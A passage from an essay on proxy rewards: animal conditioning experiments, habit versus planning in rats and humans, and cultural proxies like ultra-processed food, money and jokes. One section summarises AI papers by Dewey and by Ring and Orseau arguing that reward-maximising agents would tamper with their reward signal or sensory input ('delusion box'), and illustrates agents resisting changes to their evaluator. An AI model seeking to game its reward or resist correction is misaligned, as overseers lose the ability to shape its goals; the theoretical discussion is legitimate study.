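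The grain was real food, so the reinforcer was working properly. On Skinner's account, the timing misled the birds. Food that comes just after an act is usually a fair sign that the act produced it, and the learning rule relies on that sign because it includes only the reward that followed the act, not what would have happened otherwise. A pigeon that compared the grain it got while turning with the grain it got while standing still would have found no difference.

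Later work weakened this explanation. When Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure for *The "superstition" experiment*, their birds all came to peck in the last seconds before the food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have left each bird with its own habit. Pigeons peck at grain, so the approach of feeding time may have triggered an inherited response.

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner's who trained animals for commercial shows, saw the same thing in larger animals. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) they described a raccoon that learned to drop a coin into a container for food. When they gave it two coins, it rubbed them together, dipped them into the container and pulled them out again, sometimes for minutes. Pigs that had learned to carry big wooden coins to a bank began dropping them on the way and rooting at them with their snouts. The habit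 grew stronger over the weeks, even in a very hungry pig, until the animal was getting too little food to get through the day. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*.

The law of effect predicts that an act which delays food will die out, but the raccoons' rubbing and the pigs' rooting got stronger. A likely reason is that the coins had come to signal food, so the animals began to treat them as food. Raccoons rub and wash what they eat, and pigs root for it. The animals learned the coin as a proxy for food, but what they then did with it had evolved through natural selection. Olds's rats got the reward signal without food, whereas the Brelands' pigs could have had real food and lost it by rooting at the coins that signalled it.

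### Learning which events go together

The pigs probably came to link coins with food by classical conditioning, which Godfrey-Smith raised against Dennett's argument. He thinks this kind of learning deserves its own place in the tower and calls animals capable of it *Humean* creatures, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that ideas which occur together come to prompt each other. Skinnerian creatures learn from the consequences of their own actions, which is called *instrumental* conditioning. The questions that sort proxies give an odd result for a creature that is only Humean, because experience installed its proxy without any behaviour being varied and tested.

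Godfrey-Smith puts Humean creatures, which learn which events go together, below Skinnerian ones, which learn from the consequences of their actions. He bases this partly on which animals show each kind of learning, using a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Perry, Barron and Cheng. Classical conditioning is found almost everywhere, including in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have reported instrumental learning in bees and crabs but not in spiders or wasps, which can both learn by classical conditioning. On this evidence, all the animals that learn from consequences also learn which events go together, and many do only the latter. Godfrey-Smith admits that the lack of a report may just mean that nobody ran the right experiment.

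Classical conditioning and instrumental learning also depend on different mechanisms. Suppose a neuron that responds to food activates another neuron that triggers swallowing. A third neuron responds to a bell, but its link to the swallowing neuron is weak. If the bell keeps sounding as food arrives, the bell neuron and the swallowing neuron keep firing together. Links between neurons that fire together get stronger, so eventually the bell alone triggers swallowing. Instrumental learning also needs a way for the outcome of an act to change how likely the act is.

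A system this simple can make a mistake like the pigeons'. Godfrey-Smith cites the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who suggests that early associative learning registered only that two events occurred close together, and so picked up "superstitious" links from coincidences. Many animals now respond to whether one event actually predicts the other.

### Telling the two kinds of learning apart

When a lever slides into the cage just before food arrives, rats approach and touch it, although the food comes whether or not they do. This could be classical conditioning, in which the rats come to respond to the lever as they do to food. It could also be accidental reinforcement of the kind Skinner proposed, since the rat is often touching the lever when the food comes.

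Experimenters can separate these by withholding the reward whenever the animal responds. In *Auto-maintenance in the pigeon* (1969), Williams and Williams lit a key for a few seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, unless it pecked the key. A peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain, so a habit that depended on reward should have disappeared. Most of the birds went on pecking and lost much of their food. The pecking persists because a bird that pecks on 60 per cent of trials still sees grain follow the light on the other 40 per cent, which keeps the light a signal for grain.

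Kearns and Weiss (2004) report in *Sign-tracking (autoshaping) in rats* that rats readily approached and touched a lever paired with food, but not a lever paired with cocaine injected into a vein. This fits the explanation that rats treat the signal as they would treat the reward, because they do nothing to consume an injected drug and so would have no such behaviour to direct at the lever.

Other designs isolate one kind of learning from the start. In *sensory preconditioning*, experimenters show rats two cues in sequence without reward, later pair the second cue with food, and then test whether the first cue makes the rats look for food. If it does, the rats had linked the cues before either was paired with food. *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight* reports that a history of taking cocaine disrupts sensory preconditioning. To isolate instrumental learning,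 an experimenter can reward some rats for pushing a rod left and others for pushing it right. The rod is paired with food equally often in both groups, so this pairing can't explain why the groups push in opposite directions.

Some specialists still doubt the division. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs, whom Godfrey-Smith discusses, argues that researchers can describe most learning situations either way, and that many probably involve both processes. A rat that presses a lever for food also experiences itself pressing, and that experience predicts food much as a bell would. Brembs thinks careful experimenters can remove the classical part in some cases, and that what remains is more like learning a skill.

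Godfrey-Smith replies that prediction alone is not enough to make an animal press a lever. An animal that had learned only that pressing goes with food would be ready to eat whenever the lever went down, but however accurate its prediction, it would have no reason to push the lever itself. This is a good argument that the two abilities differ in principle, but it does not refute Brembs's practical point, because a single animal in a single experiment may be using both.

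Animals can be hard to sort into these types. The nematode, for example, learns to avoid the taste of food that has made it sick. It could be learning from a bad result, or it may have an inborn tendency to back away when unwell, which the taste now triggers because it has become a signal of illness.

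## Choosing by simulating outcomes

A rat that presses a lever only because pressing has paid off doesn't need to expect anything in particular from the lever. A Popperian creature does, because it chooses an action by working out what would follow and how good that would be. An inner model predicts the outcomes, and the evaluator scores them. For an action a,

score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × E(o)

P(o | a) is the model's probability that action a leads to outcome o, and E(o) is the evaluator's score for o. The creature takes the action with the highest total.

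Thinking harder about the consequences of actions improves P but doesn't change E. Suppose a creature's evaluator measures only sweetness. The creature can go to a fig tree, where the food has a sweetness of 5 and provides 5 units of energy, or try to get into a store of saccharin, which has a sweetness of 8 and provides no energy. It is sure it can reach the tree but gives itself only a 50% chance of getting into the store. The expected sweetness is 5 for the figs and 4 for the saccharin, so it eats the figs. Then it works out a better way into the store, which raises its chance to 90% and the saccharin's expected sweetness to 7.2. The creature now chooses the saccharin, so better planning has reduced its energy intake from 5 units to 0.

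Looking further ahead can sometimes prevent this. If the creature foresees that it will be hungry tonight unless it eats the figs, and its evaluator scores hunger at −4, the saccharin's score drops to 3.2 and the creature chooses the figs again. It has only foreseen one more consequence, which its evaluator already scored as bad. Foresight would not help if the creature lacked a nutrient whose absence it couldn't feel.

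Dennett thought bodily reactions could also serve as evaluators by judging imagined acts. One of his examples was a crawling baby that won't venture onto strong glass above a drop, even if its mother beckons from the other side and it has never fallen. The baby's fear is a proxy for danger. For its ancestors, a visible drop was almost always a real one, but the proxy is wrong when a glass floor covers the drop.

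### Making a reward worthless

Outcome devaluation can show whether an animal acts on an expected outcome, as long as the animal can't discover through its actions that the outcome's value has changed. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for by making them ill after they ate it. The control rats got an aversion to the free food instead. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

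The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding the food during the test also mattered, because otherwise a rat could have learned from the pellets themselves, without foresight, that pressing now had a bad result.

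Suppose a rat learns a value V of 1 for pressing while a pellet is worth 1, and illness then lowers the pellet's worth to −1. A purely Skinnerian rat updates V only from the results of its own presses, so V is still 1 at the start of the test and the rat presses as before. A rat that plans works out that pressing leads to a pellet now worth −1, so it holds back from the first press.

Another version of the test uses two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar solution. Just before the test, the experimenter lets the rat fill up on one of the two foods. A normal rat then presses less on the lever that used to deliver that food. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, press less on both levers. Their appetite has dropped, but they don't connect the drop with the right lever.

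Rats can lose this sensitivity with practice. Adams reported in 1982 that after long training, rats kept pressing for a food they would no longer eat. Psychologists usually explain this as a habit, driven by something like V, taking over from planning. The mistake differs from that of an animal pursuing saccharin, because the rat's evaluator already gives the food a low value, but that value no longer affects the pressing.

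It is less clear how much training it takes for a rat's lever pressing to become habitual, and whether training alone is enough. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reports a case in which it was not. The reward schedule also seems to matter. When more pressing reliably brings more food, rats tend to stay sensitive to what the food is worth. Habits form more readily if food becomes available only after varying intervals, so that extra presses earn little. Rats previously exposed to amphetamine can also press habitually after only a little training.

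A planner can also fail the test. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them without pellets when they were less hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry. They apparently had to learn by eating that pellets are worth less in that state. Until then, a rat could correctly predict that pressing brings a pellet and still use the score it had given pellets when hungry.

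Long training made this harder to correct, and Dickinson and colleagues traced the difficulty to how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not how much they had pressed. When the rats had more chances to eat the pellets while less hungry, even the overtrained ones adjusted. So an animal that keeps working for a reward it no longer needs may be acting from habit, or it may be planning with an outdated estimate of the reward's value. The experimenter can distinguish these by letting the animal sample the reward in its new state, then testing it again without any reward. An animal that plans should now hold back, while one acting purely from habit would continue.

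### A taste the rats had only ever found disgusting

In one experiment, rats revalued an outcome without tasting it again. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, squirted salt solution through tubes into the mouths of 12 rats. It was three times as salty as seawater, and rats normally won't drink anything close to that salty. Before each squirt, a metal lever slid into the cage, accompanied by a sound. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

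After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of sodium shortage. The next day the levers came in again, but without any squirts. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

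A value built up from past rewards can't explain this, because every squirt had been unpleasant and V for the lever could only be negative. The rats must have remembered what the lever predicted, a salty taste, and their altered bodies must have scored that taste afresh. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. Leaving out later rewards, it amounts to

Ṽ = r + log κ

where r is the value the rat learned in training, Ṽ is how attractive the lever is now, and κ stands for the state of the body and brain. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the lever keeps its old value. Suppose that value is −2 and salt shortage raises log κ to 5. The lever's attraction becomes 3 straight away, with no new learning. But the sugar lever became no more attractive, so κ can't be a general boost to motivation. It has to apply to salt in particular, and the formula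 doesn't explain how the brain matches a shortage of sodium to the memory of a salty taste.

Laboratory rats almost never run short of salt, but wild animals often do, so this looks like an inherited evaluator for a need that these rats had never felt. It tracks the target better than a fixed liking for salt would. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports a matching change in the dopamine neurons of rats. Their activity fell below its usual level when a rat tasted salt in its normal state, but after the rat had lost sodium, salt set off larger bursts than sugar had. The rat still recognises sodium by its taste, so a liquid that tasted of sodium but contained none should fool a rat more easily when it needed salt.

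The rats in the salt experiment weren't planning in the full sense, because the lever wasn't salty and nibbling it brought them nothing. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) therefore treats the result as classical conditioning that uses a model. The rat knows what the lever predicts and reacts to that prediction, but it doesn't compare actions by their results. In other experiments, rats that had newly become short of salt failed to perform the actions that would have obtained it until they had tasted salt while short of it. Dayan and Berridge suggest that this is because a planner has to look up what each outcome is worth, and these rats remembered salt only as nasty.

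The evidence isn't entirely consistent. Robinson and Berridge also cite reports that sodium shortage directly increased pressing on a lever that had been paired with salt. Such a lever is both a cue and something to press, so its attraction as a cue may explain the pressing. Reactions to cues also don't always adjust when a reward's value changes. In some studies, rats kept approaching a lever that signaled food after the food had started to disgust them.

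### Habit and planning in one person

A devaluation test gives one result per animal, and the reward is spoiled afterwards. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task to test for habit and planning repeatedly in the same person. On each of 201 trials, a volunteer chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to one screen 70 per cent of the time and to another 30 per cent of the time, and B had the reverse odds. Each screen offered a second choice, which might pay money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so the 17 volunteers had to keep learning.

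If A usually leads to a pink screen and B to a blue one, the trials that distinguish a habit learner from a planner are those in which someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because that choice was rewarded. A planner learns that the blue screen is a good place to be, so it switches to B, which is the best way to get there.

With numbers, suppose that A, B and both screens start with a value of 0.5 and that each result moves a value a fifth of the way towards 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. After a win on blue, the habit learner raises A to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.5. The planner raises blue to 0.6 and works out A as 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B as 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The four possible results of choosing A look like this:

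| Result of choosing A | Habit learner's values for A and B | Planner's values for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Pink (common), win | 0.60 and 0.50: repeats A | 0.57 and 0.53: repeats A |
| Blue (rare), win | 0.60 and 0.50: repeats A | 0.53 and 0.57: switches to B |
| Pink (common), no win | 0.40 and 0.50: switches to B | 0.43 and 0.47: switches to B |
| Blue (rare), no win | 0.40 and 0.50: switches to B | 0.47 and 0.43: repeats A |

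Habit learning and planning predict different choices only after rare transitions. The volunteers used both strategies. Overall, they were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as a habit learner would be, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a pure habit learner would ignore. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent on habit and 39 per cent on planning, though individuals varied a good deal.

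Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, reflected planned values as well as the prediction errors of habit learning. It reflected planned values more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. Many researchers had thought the activity reflected only prediction errors. The result counts against the idea that habit learning and planning happen in two fully separate brain systems.

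Later work has made the choices themselves harder to interpret. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) used simulations to show that planners do no better than habit learners on this task. In the worked example, the planner's better option after the win on blue beats the other by only 0.04, so someone able to plan might reasonably choose not to. A low planning score may therefore reflect a lack of effort rather than an inability to plan.

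The reverse mistake, taking a non-planner for a planner, is also possible. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) examines how changes to the task alter what each strategy predicts. Suppose that pink pays 80 per cent of the time and blue 20 per cent throughout the task, and that a person who is neither planning nor learning picks A on 80 per cent of trials, whatever happened on the last one. A win after a common transition nearly always means that he chose A and reached pink, and a loss after a rare one nearly always means that he chose A and reached blue. In both cases he repeats his choice about 76 per cent of the time, because he usually picks A. After a win that followed a rare transition, or a loss that followed a common one, he will have chosen A only half the time, so he repeats his choice 50 per cent of the time. Planning would also produce more repetition in the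 first two cases than in the last two, so his fixed preference can be mistaken for it. The drifting payoffs in the original task make such a preference less likely, but versions in which one screen stays better are open to this error.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) examines another possibility, that what looks like habit comes from treating two choices as one. A person who has learned "left, then right" as a single move may repeat the whole sequence after it wins. Her first choice then looks like a habit learner's, even if she chose the sequence by planning. One check is whether she also repeats her second choice when the first leads to a different screen.

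Researchers still use the task in altered forms. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) describes a version with spaceships and planets, 500 trials and odds of 80 to 20. Those odds raise the difference in the worked example from 0.04 to 0.06, so planning helps slightly more. These tests all measure how people pursue a reward that the experimenter has chosen. A planner is better than a habit learner at crediting the right choice for a win, but both would keep collecting worthless points unless they learned that the points were worthless.

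### How much foresight makes a Popperian creature?

Dennett counted any creature with an informed filter on its actions as Popperian, and he thought that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates qualified. His evidence included latent learning, in which rats explore a maze with no food in it and later, when food appears there, find it faster than rats new to the maze. He added that Skinner's followers had never proved that even pigeons, their favourite animals, were merely Skinnerian.

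Godfrey-Smith objects that this requires so little of a Popperian creature that Dennett "mishandles his own hierarchy". Suppose an animal has learned that a certain smell comes before a predator, and it stays in its burrow when it notices the smell. It has used experience to filter its actions, but classical conditioning is enough for that, without the animal imagining going out and being eaten. Godfrey-Smith argues that a Popperian creature must have something inside it that assesses the consequences of possible actions, because otherwise it has no inner version of generating and testing, which is what the tower is about.

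He suspects that this takes causal reasoning. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It could learn to expect fruit on windy days, or it could realise that it might shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and his colleagues gave New Caledonian crows, which are skilled tool users, a puzzle box with this kind of problem. The crows repeated actions that had brought them food but did not come up with the new action they needed, whereas two-year-old children did. Godfrey-Smith accepts that people are Popperian and thinks some mammals and birds may be too.

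The rats that passed Adams and Dickinson's test fall between the two standards. They held back from pressing the lever because of what pressing would bring, which is more than filtering their actions. But a chain of associations could produce the same behaviour. The sight of the lever might remind a rat of the pellet, and that reminder might make it feel sick. The result doesn't show that the rats thought up several actions and compared them.

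Godfrey-Smith's standard is more useful for explaining why a creature pursues a proxy, because it identifies what would have to change for the creature to act differently. The baby at the edge of the glass may fear the drop without imagining a fall, in which case learning that the glass is strong might make no difference. A creature that assesses consequences should change its behaviour when it learns that an action leads to a different outcome, and also when the outcome becomes more or less attractive. Dennett's broader category includes creatures that would respond to neither change.

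In his 2018 reply to Clatterbuck, Dennett described intermediate creatures that neither try things blindly nor test hypotheses offline but "benefit from hints embedded in their learning mechanisms", such as feelings of attraction or aversion. He treated a rat's quick aversion to food that made it ill as the extreme case in a range that includes lessons of every degree of difficulty. He still called creatures guided by such feelings "rudimentary Popperian creatures", so he had not adopted Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard, even though he separated these crude filters from full offline testing.

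Dennett thought that people often reject ideas by feel too. Some thinkers reject any hypothesis that seems to bring purposes into nature before examining it, because they dislike the feel of it. A feeling that once helped someone avoid bad ideas can then lead them to reject a good one untested. The neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had suggested to him that a problem is hard when something attractive but false stands in the way. Dennett's remedy was to practise tolerating such feelings long enough to test the idea. In another reply from the same year, Dennett (2018) noted that people often pick up the principles they use to discard options from parents, teachers or colleagues without noticing.

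### Scoring the outcome or the signal

Olds's rats had felt the electric current before they pressed a pedal to get it. If a planner knew in advance about the pedal and exactly what the current would do to its brain, whether it pressed the pedal would depend on what it scores when comparing plans.

A planner can imagine the outcome of each action and score it with its current evaluator. Another kind of planner predicts how much reward signal it will receive after each action and picks the action that brings the most. Both are Popperian because they simulate actions before taking them, and in ordinary life they may behave identically because good outcomes usually trigger the reward signal.

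A planner that uses its present evaluator and a signal maximiser can choose differently between food and direct brain stimulation. Suppose food meets 1 unit of need and produces a signal of 1, while stimulation meets no need and produces a signal of 10. If the present evaluator measures need met, the first planner scores food at 1 and stimulation at 0, so it eats. It can predict the signal of 10, but it doesn't score options by their signal. The signal maximiser does, so it presses the pedal that delivers stimulation. Even if it thought the pedal had only a one-in-five chance of working, pressing it would have an expected signal of 2, still more than food's 1. It would prefer food only if the chance fell below one in ten.

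Two papers from 2011 on idealised AI agents set out this difference. In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise reward pursues its designers' goal only while that is the best way to get the reward. He proposed an agent that instead scores possible futures with a utility function, a rule that gives a value to everything the agent might do and observe. Such an agent gains nothing by tampering with a reward signal unless its utility function values the result. Because a good utility function is hard to write by hand, Dewey suggested that the agent could consider many candidates and weight each by how likely it was to be right, given what the agent had observed.

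In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving agents a "delusion box" that lets them change their own sensory input. They argued that an agent that maximises reward would use the box to feed itself reward. An agent whose goal was to observe something in particular would also use it, because the box could supply the observation. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only one that sought knowledge had no lasting use for the box, since invented input would teach it nothing about the world. These arguments are theoretical and assume unlimited computing power, but they show that the simple contrast between the two planners is incomplete, because an evaluator that relies only on the agent's own senses can be satisfied by changing the sensory input.

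An evaluator that does read the world may still read the wrong part of it. Add a saccharin drink to the choice, and suppose the signal follows sweetness except when the current sets it off directly:

| Option | Need met | Sweetness | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saccharin drink | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct stimulation | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A planner that evaluates outcomes by how well they meet its needs chooses the food. One that evaluates them only by sweetness chooses saccharin, and the signal maximiser chooses stimulation. If the sweetness-seeking planner were offered only food and stimulation, it would choose the food, and an observer might conclude that it was pursuing nutrition. The observer would have to offer saccharin as well to discover that it wasn't.

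Real animals are harder to classify, because a present evaluator can value pleasant feelings among other outcomes. A person who refuses heroin although she believes it would feel wonderful is probably judging the life that would follow by what she cares about now. If she took it for the feeling, she could be either kind of planner. The behavior of Olds's rats is also ambiguous, because habit alone could have kept them pressing the lever after a few pulses of current.

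The two planners also differ in which changes to themselves they would accept. The signal maximiser would take a drug that made sawdust set off a signal of 10. A planner that uses its present evaluator would refuse, because a future spent eating sawdust scores nothing by its current standards. This protects the evaluator from tampering whether it is good or bad. The planner that evaluates only sweetness would also refuse a treatment that cured its taste for saccharin, because it predicts less sweetness afterwards.

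## Culture as a source of tools for pursuing proxies

A planner that cared only about sweetness could think for a lifetime without discovering saccharin. A chemist found it by accident in the late 1870s, when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands after a day in the laboratory, and everyone since has been able to use it without having to rediscover it.

Dennett credited Darwin with the insight that "design is expensive but copying designs is cheap". Richard Gregory, whose example of scissors gave Dennett the idea for Gregorian creatures, called the intelligence stored in a tool *potential* intelligence and the clever actions it makes possible *kinetic* intelligence. The more information went into making a tool, the more potential intelligence its user gets. By that standard, saccharin is an excellent tool for someone who wants sweetness, regardless of its effect on nutrition.

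Borrowed methods save a creature the work of searching. The planner that preferred figs until it found a better way into the saccharin store had to work out that route for itself, whereas a Gregorian creature could have learned it by asking someone.

Words also let a creature think about its own proxies. A rat short of sodium is drawn to salt but cannot ask why. A person who knows the word "craving" can distrust a craving, look for an easy way to satisfy it, or find out how it works. For example, Infobae's *Por qué algunos alimentos ultraprocesados pueden ser más perjudiciales que otros* (2026) explains that signals of fullness take about 20 minutes to reach the brain. A diner who learns this can wait before taking a second helping, and a food company can use it to make softer products that people finish before they feel full.

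### Makers and consumers

The food company's behavior and its customer's need separate explanations. The company may draw on decades of chemistry and market research to design the product, while the customer may respond to it much as a gull chick responds to a red rod. Calling the whole process Gregorian would explain how the product came to exist but not why people eat so much of it.

The maker may not understand the proxy either. A company that keeps the recipes that sell and drops the others will end up selling foods that suit its customers' appetites, even if nobody there knows why they sell. Dennett calls this kind of thing "competence without comprehension". In his reply to Clatterbuck, he applied the phrase to words, which he thought could benefit people who never recognised the benefit.

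One can tell the two kinds of maker apart by having them design a new product. A maker who understands the proxy can predict which version people will overeat before selling any, while one who only follows sales figures has to wait for the sales results.

### Two weeks on each menu

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, studied one family of cultural products, ultra-processed foods, by feeding the same people diets with and without them. These foods are industrial formulations made mostly from cheap extracted ingredients and additives, such as soft drinks and most packaged snacks. Ten men and ten women lived on a hospital ward for 28 days. They got about 81 per cent of their calories from ultra-processed food for two weeks and none for the other two, in random order. The researchers offered them twice the calories they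 needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two menus were designed to have similar amounts of carbohydrate, fat, protein, sugar, salt and fibre.

People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. All the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. Hall and colleagues calculated that if people eat until they have had a certain amount of protein, the slightly lower share of protein in the ultra-processed diet could explain at most half of the difference in calories.

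Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which counts against calling ultra-processed food a supernormal stimulus. But they ate the ultra-processed diet faster, by about 17 kcal a minute, and each mouthful of its food held more calories. The researchers had dissolved fibre supplements in drinks to match the diets, and these drinks lowered the average calories per gram of the ultra-processed meals to that of the unprocessed ones. Without drinks, the ultra-processed food on offer had 2.15 kcal per gram and the unprocessed food 1.15. The problem may therefore lie more in what makes people stop eating than in what makes them start. If bulk and chewing are proxies for energy eaten, 500 grams of food will feel like much the same meal whether it provides 575 kcal or 1,075.

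The participants partly compensated for this. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the same trial, found that people ate 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet but still took in about 330 fewer calories a day, according to Fox News' *People lost weight while eating significantly more food*. Going by the average energy density of the food on offer, they would have had to eat about 87 per cent more to take in as many calories as on the other diet. They filled up on fruit and vegetables and left some of the pasta, steak and cream.

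In a Dutch trial that separated texture from processing, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one of foods that people eat quickly and the other of foods they eat slowly (*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*). Participants ate 369 kcal a day more on the diet of quickly eaten foods, Infobae reports. Since both diets were ultra-processed, a good part of the effect Hall's team saw may come from soft food, which people can also cook at home.

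Hall's follow-up varied the calories per gram and the share of "hyper-palatable" foods, which combine ingredients such as fat and sugar in ways that make them hard to stop eating. Nestle (2024) relayed a preliminary finding that people ate 1,000 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet high in both than on the minimally processed diet. Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that his team was still analysing the data.

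Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, doubt that any of this shows a lasting effect. In Hall's trial, intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by 25.5 kcal a day, and they argue that the gap would have closed within two more weeks. That seems too quick, because intake on the unprocessed diet was also falling, by 7.7 kcal a day, though this could be chance. The gap still averaged 459 kcal in the second week, and counting both trends, it would take about three weeks to close. In any case, a linear trend over 14 days is a poor guide to intake in the fifth week.

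Their stronger evidence comes from other trials. Nestle notes that a study by Hamano and colleagues found a difference of 813 kcal a day, but Rutigliani and colleagues point out that it involved nine men for a week on each diet. When Preston and colleagues provided food to 43 men living at home, the men ate about as many calories on both diets but lost weight only on the one without ultra-processed food. Dicken and colleagues gave 55 adults each diet for eight weeks, both following British dietary guidelines. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a more favourable review, gives the weight loss as 2 per cent on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food. Rutigliani and colleagues add that the difference appeared only in the first of the two periods.

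*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes a trial that tested whether an ultra-processed diet changes appetite afterwards. Twenty-seven people aged 18 to 25 ate just enough to keep their weight steady, on diets matched for calories per gram among other things, and were then offered an unlimited buffet. SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat* reports that people did not eat more overall after the ultra-processed diet, but those aged 18 to 21 did. That finding needs repeating because it comes from only part of a small group. So far, there is fair evidence that manufacturers can get people to eat more for a week or two by changing the texture and density of food, but much weaker evidence that the effect lasts.

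### Is money a tool or a drug?

People did not evolve to want banknotes, yet they work harder for them than for most things. In *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley consider two explanations. People may want money as a tool, because it gets them food and shelter. Or money may act on them like a drug, imitating the effect of a natural incentive without the gain in fitness that the incentive used to bring.

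Lea and Webley concluded that the tool theory can't explain everything people do with money on its own, but can when combined with the drug theory. They suggested that money exploits human instincts for playing with objects and for trading, and that the trading instinct derives from an older tendency to help those who help in return.

Sanabria (2006) replied that conditioning offers a clearer link between evolution and money than instinct does. Money regularly comes before good things, so it could gain value just as a light does when it comes before a sweet drop.

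These explanations come apart if money stops buying anything. Suppose a government announces that the old notes will be worthless from midnight. Someone who wants them purely as a tool should stop working for them in the morning. A value that came from conditioning might survive the announcement but should fade as the notes keep failing to bring anything. If handling and trading notes satisfies an instinct directly, people should go on enjoying it long after that. (They do compete hard for toy money in board games, though wanting to win would explain this too.)

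Ross and Spurrett (2006) thought the distinction between tools and drugs was too coarse to be very useful, since even food, sex and drugs don't fit it cleanly. A hungry gourmet, for example, wants dinner for both its nourishment and its taste. They also argued that the resemblance between problem gamblers and drug addicts is literal, not just metaphorical, so the comparison with drugs may fit some pursuit of money better than Lea and Webley claimed.

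Walsh (2006) objected that the two theories leave no room for a rational person to value money for its own sake. This is a fair warning about proxies in general, because showing that a desire began as a proxy explains where it came from but doesn't settle whether it is worth having.

### Jokes and the pleasure of catching a mistake

In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Dennett and Reginald Adams argued that comedy exploits a reward too. To keep up with events, the brain constantly makes quick assumptions, and some of them are wrong. A wrong assumption that goes unnoticed can do damage later, so on their account natural selection made it pleasant to catch one. That pleasure is what people feel when they find something funny.

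A joke is designed to make listeners assume something false and then correct it. In one old example, a man hopes to die peacefully in his sleep like his grandfather, and not screaming like the passengers in his grandfather's car. Without noticing, listeners assume the grandfather died in bed, until the last few words reveal that he fell asleep while driving. They get the reward for correcting a belief, although they held it for only a few seconds and it was about a fictional man.

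The comedian doesn't need to know this theory. She tries lines on audiences, keeps the ones that get laughs and borrows the rest of her craft from other comedians. Saccharin still tastes sweet after many tastings, but if Hurley, Dennett and Adams are right, a joke should lose much of its force once the listener knows the trick, because the listener will then notice the assumption.

Many jokes wear out like this, but so does most entertainment, so this does little to support the theory. The fact that jokes often depend on false assumptions isn't independent support either, since the theory was meant to explain that fact. A better test would vary how firmly listeners were committed to the assumption and see whether their pleasure varied with it.

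### Testing whether a behaviour comes from culture

One can test whether pursuing a proxy depends on an inherited tool by comparing agents who have the tool with similar agents who don't. Dennett's example from nature is termite fishing: some wild chimpanzees push sticks into termite nests and pull them out covered in insects, while others leave the termites alone. But groups of wild animals may also differ in their genes, their hunger or the termites available, so comparing them can mislead.

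An experimenter can control for this and also check how the behaviour spreads. Suppose a box of sweets opens if someone lifts a lid or slides a panel. Twenty children watch a person lift the lid, another twenty watch a person slide the panel, and a third group sees nobody open it. If 18 of the first group lift and 17 of the second slide, most of them have copied. If about 14 in every group lift, lifting is probably the easier method and the children are finding it on their own. To test for instruction, the experimenter can give a fourth group written directions and nobody to watch. If these children use the described method more often than the third group does, they must have learned it from the directions.

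Hall's trial shows only how having the products, compared with not having them, affected people's eating. Culture supplied the food, but the participants overate because of their own appetites, without learning to do so from anyone in the ward.

### Copying without planning

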